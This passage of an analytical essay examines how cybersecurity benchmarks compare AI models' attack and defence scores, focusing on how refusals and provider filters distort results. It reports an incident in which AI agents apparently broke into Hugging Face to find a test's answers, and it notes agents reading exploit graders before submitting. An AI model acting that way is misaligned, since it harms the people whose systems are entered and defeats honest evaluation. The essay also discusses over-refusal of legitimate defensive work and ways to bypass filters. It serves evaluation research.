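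Lee and Brumley (2026), in *EXPLOITBENCH*, tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. After the runs, they checked for refusals and other problems to flag for human review, but this audit played no part in the scoring. On the defence side, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count an attempt in CWE-bench as a failure if the model's provider declines it, for example because a safety filter blocks the task. Anyone subtracting one benchmark's score from the other's would need to know how many refusals each score included.

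Access can differ within a benchmark too. Lee and Brumley reached eight of their models through ordinary public interfaces, and the ninth, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, through a collaboration agreement. In the main test, Mythos Preview got as far as running its own code on the target for 18 of the 41 flaws, and none of the public models did so for any. This could partly reflect restrictions on the public models. The scores for each stage of an attack show that these models weren't refusing outright, since each ran the vulnerable code for at least 38 of the flaws, but they could still have held back at the more dangerous stages.

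GPT-6 Astra refused all of Saebo and colleagues' attack tasks. In defensive work, it passed 64.2% of its CWE-bench attempts at finding and repairing flaws, so at most 35.8% can have been refusals. The true figure could be far lower, as the model may have tried and failed in most of the remaining attempts.

Astra's results were also unusually consistent. It had four attempts at each of the 250 tasks, and passed all four on 138 tasks, one to three on 44 and none on 68. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks. A filter that blocked the same tasks every time would produce a pattern like Astra's, but so would a model with steady skills. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have released the records of 4,400 attempts on the public tasks, which would let others check which explanation is right.

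### Hints, difficulty, grading and tools

How much an agent knows at the start can decide which side comes out ahead. In Zhang and colleagues' scaffold for BountyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5% of the flaws when it had the full report, but succeeded on only 5% of Detect tasks when it had no information. Its Patch score, with details of the flaw supplied, was 60%. Patching therefore trailed attack by 7.5 points when the attacker had the report, and led by 55 points when the attacker had to find the flaw first. The researchers found no refusals from this agent, so refusals caused none of that difference.

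Hints had a similar effect in EVMbench. Peng and colleagues cite OpenAI tests in which GPT-5.2 received a hint about which mechanism in the contract was faulty. It patched 90.2% of the flaws in the Patch set and exploited 76.4% of those in the Exploit set, so it scored higher on defence, the reverse of the benchmark's general pattern. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that any benchmark that gives the patching agent a PoC should also publish the score without it. For paired scores, it would make sense to publish results without such help for both attack and defence.

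Training data can give models unintended hints. About 36 of the 40 code repositories in EVMbench date from before August 2025, so newer models may have been trained on the published audit reports. A report that explains an attack step by step could help a model more with exploiting a flaw than with patching it, while a published fix could help more with patching. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues guard against memorised fixes by planting new flaws in real software and checking that the published patch for the old flaw doesn't pass.

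Difficulty matters because there is no natural way to say that an attack task and a defence task are equally hard. The comparison depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as a successful attack. In Lee and Brumley's main test, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws in V8 (66%) but never managed to run its own code. An evaluator could report its attack score on those flaws as 66% or as zero. If the defence score were 50%, attack would be ahead by 16 points under the first definition and behind by 50 under the second.

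The choice of targets can also reverse a gap. On the original EVMbench flaws, Peng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.5% on Detect and 58.3% on Exploit. They then collected 22 real thefts from smart contracts that happened after the models' release. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade (65%), but none of the five models tested made a profitable attack on any of the 22. These attacks were harder because the agents had no hints, worked on a copy of the real blockchain and had to make a net profit within six hours. Peng and colleagues attributed the failures to agents that never settled on a strategy, gave up after failed transactions or couldn't chain the steps together. Some agents may have given up out of reluctance, but a lack of skill seems the simpler explanation.

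Grading rules can favour either side. The Exploit score in EVMbench includes partial credit for draining some of the funds, while a patch has to pass every test. In BountyBench, the attacking agent can read the script that checks its exploit and test its work before submitting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 20 of its 27 successful exploits in the researchers' scaffold. The patching agent never sees some of the checks its repair has to pass. GPT-5.2's Exploit score in EVMbench rose from 76.4% to 95.8% when it received hints about the grading as well as about the faulty mechanism, so most of its remaining failures came from not knowing exactly what the grader required.

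Some scoring rules, including BountyBench's, give defenders too much credit, because a patch that stops the one known exploit may leave others open. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* suggests also running the tests that the software's developers wrote, and reporting that stricter score next to the usual one. A Patch score of 90% might fall noticeably under the stricter rule, which would narrow the gap between the defence and attack scores.

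Small changes to a scaffold can affect results even when every agent has good tools. Lee and Brumley added short prompts during a run, for example when a model stopped before using up its budget. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 reached the middle stage of an attack on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8 instead of 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. An evaluator who prompted agents this way on the attack tasks but not on the defence tasks could shift the gap between attack and defence scores in either direction, depending on the model.

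## What happens when refusals are counted separately?

BountyBench gives one refusal rate for each agent, so readers can't tell how many of the refusals were on attack tasks. CyberDualEval, which Saebo and colleagues published in November 2026, records refusals separately for each type of task. It also has automatic checks for about a third of the work, and for that third readers can tell what a model refused from what it tried and failed.

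### Three phases for each flaw

The benchmark has 430 tasks, each about one known flaw. Nearly half (207) come from Vulhub, a collection of vulnerable web services that run in containers. Another 135 come from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, and 74 come from CyberGym, a benchmark of memory errors in real software. The remaining 14 come from CyBench, a set of hacking-contest challenges. Saebo and colleagues split every task into an analysis phase, a PoC phase and an exploit phase, which makes 1,290 phases for each model.

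In the analysis phase, the agent gets the source code without a description of the flaw, and has to find and explain a flaw. In the PoC phase, it gets the code and the description, and has to give a minimal demonstration of the flaw. In the exploit phase, it gets the same material but has to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running code on the server or stealing private data. The agent starts each phase with a clean workspace and no memory of the others, so a refusal in one can't carry over into the next. It can use up to five million tokens per phase.

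Analysis counts as defence, and exploits as attack. No phase requires a patch, so defence here means only diagnosis. Automatic checks cover 401 phases: 190 analyses, 125 PoCs and 86 exploits. Saebo and colleagues chose these phases because they could check them reliably, so the sample is not random.

### How dangerous is a proof of concept?

PoCs can fall on either side, so the three security experts rated them. A level 1 PoC only shows that the flaw exists, for example by crashing the program, and only an expert exploit developer could turn it into an attack. A level 2 PoC gives the attacker limited control, such as the ability to overwrite a small piece of memory. A level 3 PoC has dangerous capabilities that still need work, such as making a server send requests inside its own network. A level 4 PoC is already an attack, or becomes one when somebody changes a command or a file name. The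 PoC that deletes a dental clinic's appointments would be level 4.

For their main results, Saebo and colleagues count levels 1 and 2 as safe (157 PoCs) and levels 3 and 4 as risky (273). Together with the analyses and exploits, that gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

The experts' agreement was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.615, with a 95% interval from 0.560 to 0.665. Krippendorff suggested 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

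The ratings do seem to track danger on average. Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to build exploits with and without a working PoC. Level 4 PoCs raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. Level 3 PoCs raised DeepSeek's successes from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks, and MiMo's from 11 to 18.

The disagreement between the experts affects attack and defence scores less than one would expect from the alpha. Analyses always count as safe and exploits as risky, however the experts judged the PoC. Five of the ten models also refused every PoC, so reclassifying a PoC from safe to risky doesn't change how those models treated it.

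### Recording a refusal in three steps

The first two steps are to search for filter messages and for the marker that a model prints when it declines. Saebo and colleagues stop a run as soon as a filter reroutes it to another model.

Stopping there matters because hand-overs are easy to miss. The researchers tested the two Claude Opus models in Claude Code, where automatic switching is on by default, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), the response a programmer receives through Anthropic's interface contains a marker where the second model took over. But later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the second model with no marker, and only the usage record reliably shows which model answered.

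In the third step, Saebo and colleagues read the transcript of any run that ended with no submission, filter message, refusal marker or exhausted budget. Such runs were rare, occurring in three of 1,290 phases for DeepSeek. The review can catch a model that quietly gives up, but not one that submits a deliberately weak script, because that run ends with a submission.

Some missing answers have nothing to do with safety. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark whose questions are hidden in stories, counts filter blocks, connection failures and invalid answers separately. Kimi K3 lost 157 of 600 attempts to connection failures and none to filters. If the evaluators had counted every missing answer as a refusal, Kimi K3 would have appeared to refuse in about a quarter of its attempts.

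When attack and defence scores are paired, refusals should also be counted the same way in both. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests agents on attack with CyBench and on defence with BOTS v1, a set of questions about recorded attacks. A CyBench run counts as refused only if it also failed, whereas on BOTS v1 any refusal in the transcript counts, even if the agent later answered correctly. An agent that behaved identically on both could therefore have a higher refusal rate on defence.

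### What the ten models did

Five of the seven closed models refused all 860 PoC and exploit phases: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. These five accepted between 37.6% and 72.4% of safe requests. Astra accepted the most and refused only five of the 430 analyses. Opus 5.5 accepted the fewest. Since it refused every PoC, its 37.6% amounts to about 221 analyses, or roughly half of them.

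The other two closed models did some of the attack work. GPT-5.6 Terra refused only 41 of 430 PoCs, but 31 of 50 exploits in a smaller test. It passed 41.4% of the checked risky phases, and Opus 4.8 passed 21.6%.

The three open-weight models almost never refused. Out of 1,290 phases, GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek five and MiMo ten. They passed 61.9–68.2% of the checked safe phases and 59.3–63.6% of the risky ones.

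Saebo and colleagues combine the two kinds of mistake into a "refusal quality" score, which adds the share of safe requests accepted to the share of risky requests refused and subtracts one. A model that accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero. A simple rule of accepting all analyses and refusing all PoCs and exploits would score 0.733. Astra scored highest of any model, at 0.724, without distinguishing between safe and risky PoCs.

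The model's refusals depended on the type of task rather than how dangerous it was. This pattern is especially bad for comparing attack with defence, because nearly all the refusals are on one side.

A combined score can also hide large differences. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 had almost the same refusal quality (0.555 and 0.554), but Sol passed no risky phases and Opus 4.8 passed about a fifth of them.

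Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, found a similar contrast between open and closed models. On 1,849 misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, while every closed model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%. The open model's 44% suggests that near-universal compliance may be specific to CyberDualEval's tasks. Exploiting a known flaw in an isolated container probably looks less malicious than many misuse prompts.

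### Did the filter refuse, or the model?

Provider filters caused all but 28 of the closed models' recorded refusals. Those 28 came from GPT-6.1 Terra (14), GPT-5.6 Terra (7), Opus 5.5 (5) and Astra (2). All ten of MiMo's refusals also came from a filter, which was run by the company that hosted the model for the test. An evaluator who wants to test an open-weight model without filters may therefore have to run it on their own machines.

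The same pattern appears in biology. Wintermute et al. (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold on BioSecBench-Refusal, which has 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Refusals came most often from a provider filter, before the agent had begun to reason.

Without the filters, models from different developers would probably have behaved differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers face. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often, so the filter was probably its main obstacle. With its filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol still completed only 2% of OpenAI's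 advanced cyber requests. CyberDualEval records filter refusals for both models, but removing the filter would probably raise the attack score much more for Opus 5.5 than for Sol.

The count of filter refusals may also include a few refusals by the models themselves. Bricken and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface gives the same stop reason, "refusal", whether a classifier blocks the request or the model declines it. An evaluator who used only the stop reason would count both together. An extra field usually names the classifier, but it can be empty. The overlap matters little for Opus 5.5, where all but five refusals were hand-overs to another model, but it could affect the count for Opus 4.8.

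Whether the filter or the model refuses can depend on what the agent has already done. In a side experiment, Saebo and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Terra keep its earlier work as it moved from analysis to PoC to exploit. Filter refusals fell from 43 to 35 and the model's own rose from one to six, while the total barely changed (44 to 41). The experiment covered 50 tasks in a single run, so the shift could be chance. But the model can refuse only if the filter hasn't already ended the run, so fewer filter blocks give the model more opportunities to refuse.

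Some models also refuse because of what they discover during a task. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) ran each model five times on 20 challenges in the Codex scaffold. GPT-5.2 had a refusal rate of 62%, and thirteen of its refusals came after the agent recognised that it was working in a production environment, meaning a system in real use.

### Refusals that come after the work is done

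The closed models differed widely in how much work they did before a refusal. Astra's refusals were immediate in 863 of 865 cases. Saebo and colleagues give these averages for other models:

| Model | Average tokens used before a refusal |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 262 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1,538 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26,533 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 246,873 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 367,169 |

The newer GPT models refuse far earlier in a run than the ones they replaced. An immediate refusal gives no evidence of ability, but a late one may give quite a lot, because the agent has had time to write and test code, and its files are still in the workspace when the run ends.

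Saebo and colleagues found the 12 refused runs with working results by running the usual checks on the files left by refused runs. Opus 4.8 had left five PoCs, all at level 3 or 4, and three exploits. GPT-5.6 Terra had left one level 3 PoC and three exploits.

The true number is probably higher than 12, because the automatic checks cover only about a quarter of the PoC and exploit phases. A refused run on an unchecked task could have left a working exploit that nobody detected.

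How to score such a run depends on what is being measured. An evaluator measuring ability should count it as a success, because the model did the job. One measuring what customers can obtain should probably do the same if the files are on the customer's own computer, since the refusal came too late to withhold them. If the filter had also kept the customer from getting the files, that evaluator should count the run as a failure. Anyone studying how often safeguards act should still count it as a refusal.

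The choice has a modest effect on the totals. If the published scores treat all 12 phases as failures, as the definitions suggest, then counting them as successes would raise Opus 4.8's score on risky phases from 21.6% to 26.5% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 41.4% to 43.8%. The rule in *Beyond Success Rate* could give credit in these cases because it stops the run at the first refusal and then scores whatever the agent has produced.

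Late refusals could also bias the success rate among accepted tasks. A filter flags text and code that resemble an attack, and an agent's output resembles one more closely as it nears a working exploit. The filter may therefore be most likely to stop runs that are about to succeed, which would make the model look less able than it is. Nobody has tested this directly, but evaluators could check the files from every refused run and publish how many passed.

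### What a zero says about ability

Claude Fable 5.1's results on EnigmaForge show that a score full of refusals can reveal little about a model's ability. A filter blocked 585 of its 600 attempts, although the benchmark has nothing to do with hacking. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through, several of which were among the hardest in the set. A leaderboard that counted blocks as failures would have placed it near the bottom.

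Opus 5.5 is a similar case on the attack side of CyberDualEval. Its published scores imply that it passed 147 of the 190 checked analyses, or 77%, and it passed none of the 86 checked exploits, so the reported gap is 77 points. But it refused every exploit, so its true exploit score could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the true gap could be anything from −23 to about +78 points. The top of that range is implausible because Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 equals or beats Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it offers to vetted security professionals, on every cyber evaluation in the system card.

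The three open-weight models had much smaller differences between safe and risky requests. The published ranges imply that each model scored at most 9 points higher, or 2 points lower, on safe requests than on risky ones. With 239 checked safe phases and 162 risky ones, each difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so the results are compatible with no difference.

The benchmark is much stronger evidence that refusals create nearly all of the closed models' gaps between attack and defence than that these models would do about equally well at both without refusals. The closed models' zeros are certainly due to refusals. But the near-equal scores come from other models and depend on which tasks have automatic checks.

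### Are the safe and risky scores comparable?

The safe and risky scores come from different flaws. The checked phases are spread very unevenly across the four sources:

| Source | Analysis | PoC | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| CyberGym | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit-DB | 79 | 74 | 17 |
| Vulhub | 27 | 44 | 60 |
| Total | 190 | 125 | 86 |

More than a third of the checked analyses concern CyberGym's memory errors, but none of the exploits do. Vulhub's web services supply 70% of the exploits but only 14% of the analyses. If web flaws are easier to exploit than memory errors are to diagnose, the attack score would overstate attack skill.

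The agents also start with different information. Only the exploiting agent has a description of the flaw, though in the checked phases the analysing agent knows which files to search and has a list of possible flaw types. The analysing agent can also get credit for finding a different real flaw in the same files. As in BountyBench and EVMbench, such differences can determine which side scores higher, so two scores near 60% don't show that a model is equally good at both jobs.

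The comparison also depends on where the experts draw the line between safe and risky PoCs. If only level 1 PoCs count as safe, Opus 5.5 beats DeepSeek on safe requests by 66.2% to 63.1%. If level 2 also counts as safe, DeepSeek is ahead. This adds only 17 checked PoCs to the safe set, but Opus 5.5 refused all of them, so the lead changes even though both models' abilities are the same.

The checked phases are also unrepresentative in how often Opus 5.5 refused. Its success rate of 78.1% on the checked requests it accepted implies that it accepted about 188 of the 190 checked analyses (99%). It accepted only about 221 of all 430 analyses, so it accepted roughly 33 of the 240 unchecked ones (about 14%).

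One possible reason is that 180 of the unchecked analyses come from Vulhub, where the agent can nearly always interact with a running service. Anthropic lists penetration testing among the requests that trigger its cyber filter, and says the filter examines everything the model reads, including files. Probing a live service may look like an attack even when the task is to explain a flaw. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says all users can still look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, which is closer to what most of the checked analyses involve.

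The 78.1% covers almost all the checked analyses, so it isn't a score on a few easy ones that happened to get past the filter. But it is very weak evidence about the kind of analysis that Opus 5.5 usually refuses.

GPT-5.6 Terra's PoC refusals shifted in the opposite direction, from 9.5% across the whole benchmark to 26% (13 of 50) in a subset of tasks that all have checked PoCs. An evaluator can't assume that a refusal rate from the full benchmark applies to the subset, and a correction that combines the two could be badly wrong.

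The open and closed models were also set up differently. The Opus models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex, and the open-weight models in a simpler scaffold reached through OpenRouter. Saebo and colleagues left reasoning effort at each provider's default, which was medium for the GPT models and Opus 5.5, high for Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek, and maximum for GLM 5.3. These differences couldn't explain why five models refused all 860 phases while GLM refused none, but they could easily explain a gap of several points in success rates. The open models' lead on safe requests therefore doesn't show that they are better at security work.

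Each model also had only one run per phase, and the results have no error bars. I expect Astra's blanket refusals would look much the same in a second run. The refusals from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra could change more, because they often depend on what the agent writes hundreds of thousands of tokens into a run.

The existing records might allow a fairer comparison. In the 50-task subset, which Saebo and colleagues also used to test whether a stated purpose changes refusals, 35 flaws have a checked analysis and 40 have a checked exploit, so at least 25 have both. Scoring the open-weight models on those flaws alone would compare attack with defence on the same software, with almost no refusals. The sample would be small, and the exploiting agent would still have a description that the analysing agent lacked, but differences in the mix of flaws could no longer bias the result.

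## Do refusals lower the defence score too?

Besides writing patches, defenders read malware, trace exploits and attack their own systems to test them, and AI models refuse some of this work. Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, declined about half of the requests to diagnose a flaw in CyberDualEval. How much refusals lower a defence score depends on which defence tasks the benchmark contains.

### Requests from a defence competition

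The most detailed comparison of defensive tasks comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which researchers at Scale AI published in March 2026. They studied how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B responded to 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All three models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's models refuse, but they show how much refusals can depend on the kind of task.

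The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. These figures are consistent only if each request went to a single model, so the models may have faced somewhat different requests.

The differences between tasks were larger. The table applies the refusal rates for five tasks to the invented model from the earlier example. That model could solve 60% of both the attack and the defence tasks, but refusals lower its attack score to 36.

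| Defence task | Refusal rate in the study | Defence score | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% | 34 | −2 |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% | 39 | +3 |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% | 46 | +10 |
| Incident response | 18.9% | 49 | +13 |
| Log analysis | 0% | 60 | +24 |

An evaluator who tested defence with log analysis would report a 24-point advantage for defence. One who used system hardening (making a system's settings more secure) would report almost no gap. The second result is correct, but only because refusals lower the attack and hardening scores by similar amounts, and both scores are far too low as measures of ability.

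### How reliable are the refusal rates?

The researchers detected refusals by searching responses for typical phrases, and they counted deflections and vague advice as well as plain refusals. Some of the phrases were warnings, such as "potentially malicious". A helpful answer about securing a network could easily contain that phrase, so the 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening may be too high.

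Three of the researchers also labelled 200 responses by hand. The phrase search flagged 100 of them as refusals, the researchers' majority vote flagged 70, and the two methods agreed on 160 responses. So 35 of the 100 responses flagged by the search weren't refusals, and the search missed five refusals.

The rates published in *Defensive Refusal Bias* may not be upper bounds, although the paper concludes that they are. The search flagged half of the hand-labelled sample but only 12.2% of the full dataset, so flagged responses must have been overrepresented in the sample. If the researchers drew half of the sample from flagged responses and half from the rest, the same error rates would mean about 102 false alarms and 105 missed refusals in the full dataset. The overall rate would be about right, but the rates for individual tasks could still be too high or too low.

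### Trigger words and meaning

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 security-sensitive words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. *Defensive Refusal Bias* calls the two groups semantically equivalent, but they contain different requests rather than two wordings of the same ones, so some of the difference may come from what the students were asking for.

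The study gives two reasons to doubt that removing such words from the defence tasks would prevent refusals. First, the words were rare. The published rates imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained one, and that these requests account for about 36 of the 291 refusals. Rewording all of them could have prevented at most one refusal in eight.

The second reason comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained classifiers to predict refusals. One classifier used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. Another used only whether a request contained a trigger word or a claim of authorisation. The researchers compared them by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen accepted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect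 ranking gives 1. The classifier that used embeddings reached 0.827, while the one that used trigger words and authorisation claims reached 0.572. Using the category of task gave only 0.569.

The researchers conclude that the models respond to how close a request is in meaning to harmful content, rather than to a list of forbidden words. That is plausible, but the comparison of classifiers exaggerates the contrast. Roughly four in five refusals involved requests with neither a trigger word nor a claim of authorisation, so the weaker classifier had no information to use in most cases. Embeddings also reflect a text's wording, not only its subject. Trigger words could still have a strong effect on the few requests that contain them.

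Refusals also clustered by subject. For each request, the researchers found the ten others with the most similar embeddings. The models had refused 32.7% of these neighbours when the original request was refused, and 12.3% when it was accepted. An evaluator who drops refused tasks from a defence benchmark may therefore remove most of one kind of work and none of another.

### Claims of authorisation

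In this study, the models refused a larger share of the requests that said the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the student's defending team or some other sign of permission, and 11.6% of the rest. Among requests that contained a trigger word, they refused 50.0% of those with a claim of authorisation and 28.7% of those without. The 50.0% figure is weak evidence, because the published rates imply that it represents only five refusals out of ten requests.

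Students may have mentioned their permission mainly when they were asking for something that sounded dangerous, in which case the claim might have had no effect. To check, the researchers had a language model remove the claims while keeping the technical request, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claims caused refusals. However, models don't always give the same answer twice, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* reports no second run with the original wording. If the researchers re-ran only the refused requests, as one passage suggests, the models would probably have answered some of them on a second try even with the claims left in.

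The researchers suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers make them too. Newer models may behave differently, and agents' system prompts often describe the agent as an authorised defender. An evaluator who adds a statement of permission to only one side of a benchmark could therefore change the gap between attack and defence scores, in a direction that is hard to predict without testing.

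### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, showed in July 2026 that newer models also refuse defensive work. The intruder was an AI agent, and OpenAI later reported that its own models were responsible. They had broken in to look for the answers to a hacking test they were taking.

Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the staff first tried frontier models through commercial interfaces. The analysis meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese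 company Z.ai, on their own machines. By their account, they did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face gave more detail in a second post on 27 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". An extract in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) adds that the intruder had encrypted its payloads, and that open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, helped the staff decipher most of them.

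GLM-5.2's success shows that a current model could do the work, so the closed models were probably held back by refusals rather than difficulty. They would have scored low on a defence benchmark made from the same log, for much the same reason they score low on attack.

We can't tell from the posts how far refusals would lower the defence score, because they give no count of refusals and don't separate blocks by a provider filter from refusals by the model itself. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, although it says the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

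*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar experience without an intrusion. A team using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had security requests refused, and Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan software called OpenWorker. That software was ordinary code, not an attacker's commands, so a defence task can trigger a refusal even when it contains no real attack.

Whether a model refuses can depend on the kind of help requested, even when the code stays the same. Willison (2026) relays security specialist Kate Moussouris's account of a test on software with known and planted flaws, in which Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but answered a request to fix it. A benchmark that measures defence by diagnosis would have recorded a refusal on that code, while one that measures it by patching could have recorded a success.

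### Labelling tasks by their content

If refusals depend on what a task involves, the label "attack" or "defence" doesn't give an evaluator enough information to predict them. One student in the competition asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. *Defensive Refusal Bias* counts the request as defensive because a defending student made it, but an attacker could use the same tool.

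Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a more detailed way to describe requests. The framework comes from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. It is meant to help developers decide what their models should refuse, but its labels could also describe the tasks in a benchmark.

They start from a pair of prompts that ask for exactly the same actions with different introductions. Three frontier models refused one and complied with the other. Since users can lie about their purpose, the framework ignores it and rates the technical content on five dimensions:

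| Dimension | What it rates | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none to near-full automation |
| Offensive Risk | The expected harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | The expertise that a correct response would show | Non-expert to expert |
| Defensive Benefit | How far the response could improve security | Negligible to essential |
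| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users would make the request | Extremely rare to extremely common |

A series of requests about one private codebase shows how the first dimension works. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Looking for common security flaws makes a minimal contribution, because an attacker would still have to exploit them. Also writing an exploit makes a meaningful contribution. If the model then finds targets on the internet and runs the exploit against them, it has automated nearly the whole attack.

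The dimensions can separate tasks that older classifications treat as the same. Linder and colleagues compare two requests to make software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. Three standard descriptions of how attacks work put both requests in the same category, but the experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among honest users. An evaluator who used one task as a stand-in for the other could get a different refusal rate.

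Experts developed the dimensions by writing harmless, ambiguous and malicious prompts, rating them, and looking for pairs that looked similar but seemed to deserve different decisions. When such a pair got the same ratings, they revised the definitions. A developer can turn the ratings into rules. The strictest example rule in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate.

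For paired scores, an evaluator could rate every attack and defence task by how much it would contribute to an attack, and report the refusal rate at each level. Suppose half of the defence tasks contribute nothing to an attack and the model refuses none of them, while the other half contribute a little and it refuses 40%. The overall refusal rate is 20%, but it would be zero or 40% if the benchmark contained only one kind of task. The breakdown would let readers see how much the reported gap between attack and defence depends on the mix of tasks.

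The ratings might also show that refusals depend on something other than attack material. The framework's example of an "essential" defensive benefit is a request to configure and harden an organisation's security systems. System hardening had the highest refusal rate in the competition data, although it seems to involve less attack material than malware analysis. Either the phrase search wrongly counted many responses there as refusals, or the models refused tasks partly for reasons other than their resemblance to attacks.

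Linder and colleagues don't test whether their ratings predict refusals, and the ratings depend on expert judgement. Their annotators disagreed, for example, about how much expertise it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. Linder and colleagues describe the frequency ratings as highly subjective and recommend using real traffic data instead. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a shorter account of the framework, uses only low, moderate and high ratings, which would be easier to apply to hundreds of tasks but would hide some differences between them.

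The framework also rates each request on its own, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. An agent asked for a patch might write an exploit to check that the patch works, and a filter could stop the run at that point. A label based only on the original request would miss this. Evaluators would also need to record where in each defence run a refusal happened and what the agent was doing.

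## What does a helpful-only model tell us?

Refusals can lower a model's defence score as well as its attack score, so comparing the two abilities requires a version of the model that attempts both kinds of task. A helpful-only model is meant to be that version, but developers make such models in different ways, and each method leaves something that can still distort the comparison.

### Three ways to stop a model refusing

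Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then train it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests (post-training). Along the way, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If refusal training comes last, the checkpoint from just before it is already a helpful-only model.

Often no checkpoint has all of the released model's skills and none of its refusals. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, Beam, from the AI company Reflection. Reflection trained two models from the same pretrained checkpoint, one for skills such as coding and one for safety and general behaviour, and then merged them by training Beam to learn from both. The skills model is the closest to a helpful-only Beam, but it never had the other model's training, and Beam may have gained or lost skill in the merger.

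Another way is separate post-training, in which the developer either leaves refusals out from the start or retrains the finished model to comply, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The easiest way is to switch off the provider's filters and use the deployed weights, which leaves the model otherwise unchanged but also keeps its trained refusals.

| Method | What it removes | What can still distort the comparison |
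|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Filters and later refusal training | Refusals learned earlier; skills not yet learned |
| Separate post-training | Filters and most trained refusals | Leftover refusals; skills gained or lost in retraining |
| Deployed weights without filters | Filters | All trained refusals |

None of these methods changes the scaffold's system prompt, so an evaluator has to check that separately.

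Bowen and colleagues set two conditions for a proper test model. It should comply with every request it can carry out, and it should be at least roughly as capable as the deployed model on subjects where neither refuses. Deployed weights without filters usually fail the first condition, and an early checkpoint may fail the second. Evaluators can check both conditions by publishing the test model's refusal rate on the attack tasks and its score on harmless ones.

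### Why test both versions?

Bowen and colleagues want developers to test models with and without safeguards because the two results together support decisions that neither supports alone. They distinguish four combinations:

| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to offer online or as open weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a stronger model |
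| Dangerous ability found | May be safe online with restrictions; the weights need protection | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

They apply the scheme to the four 2024 models in their chemistry test, using accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and compliance with the 39 unsafe open requests.

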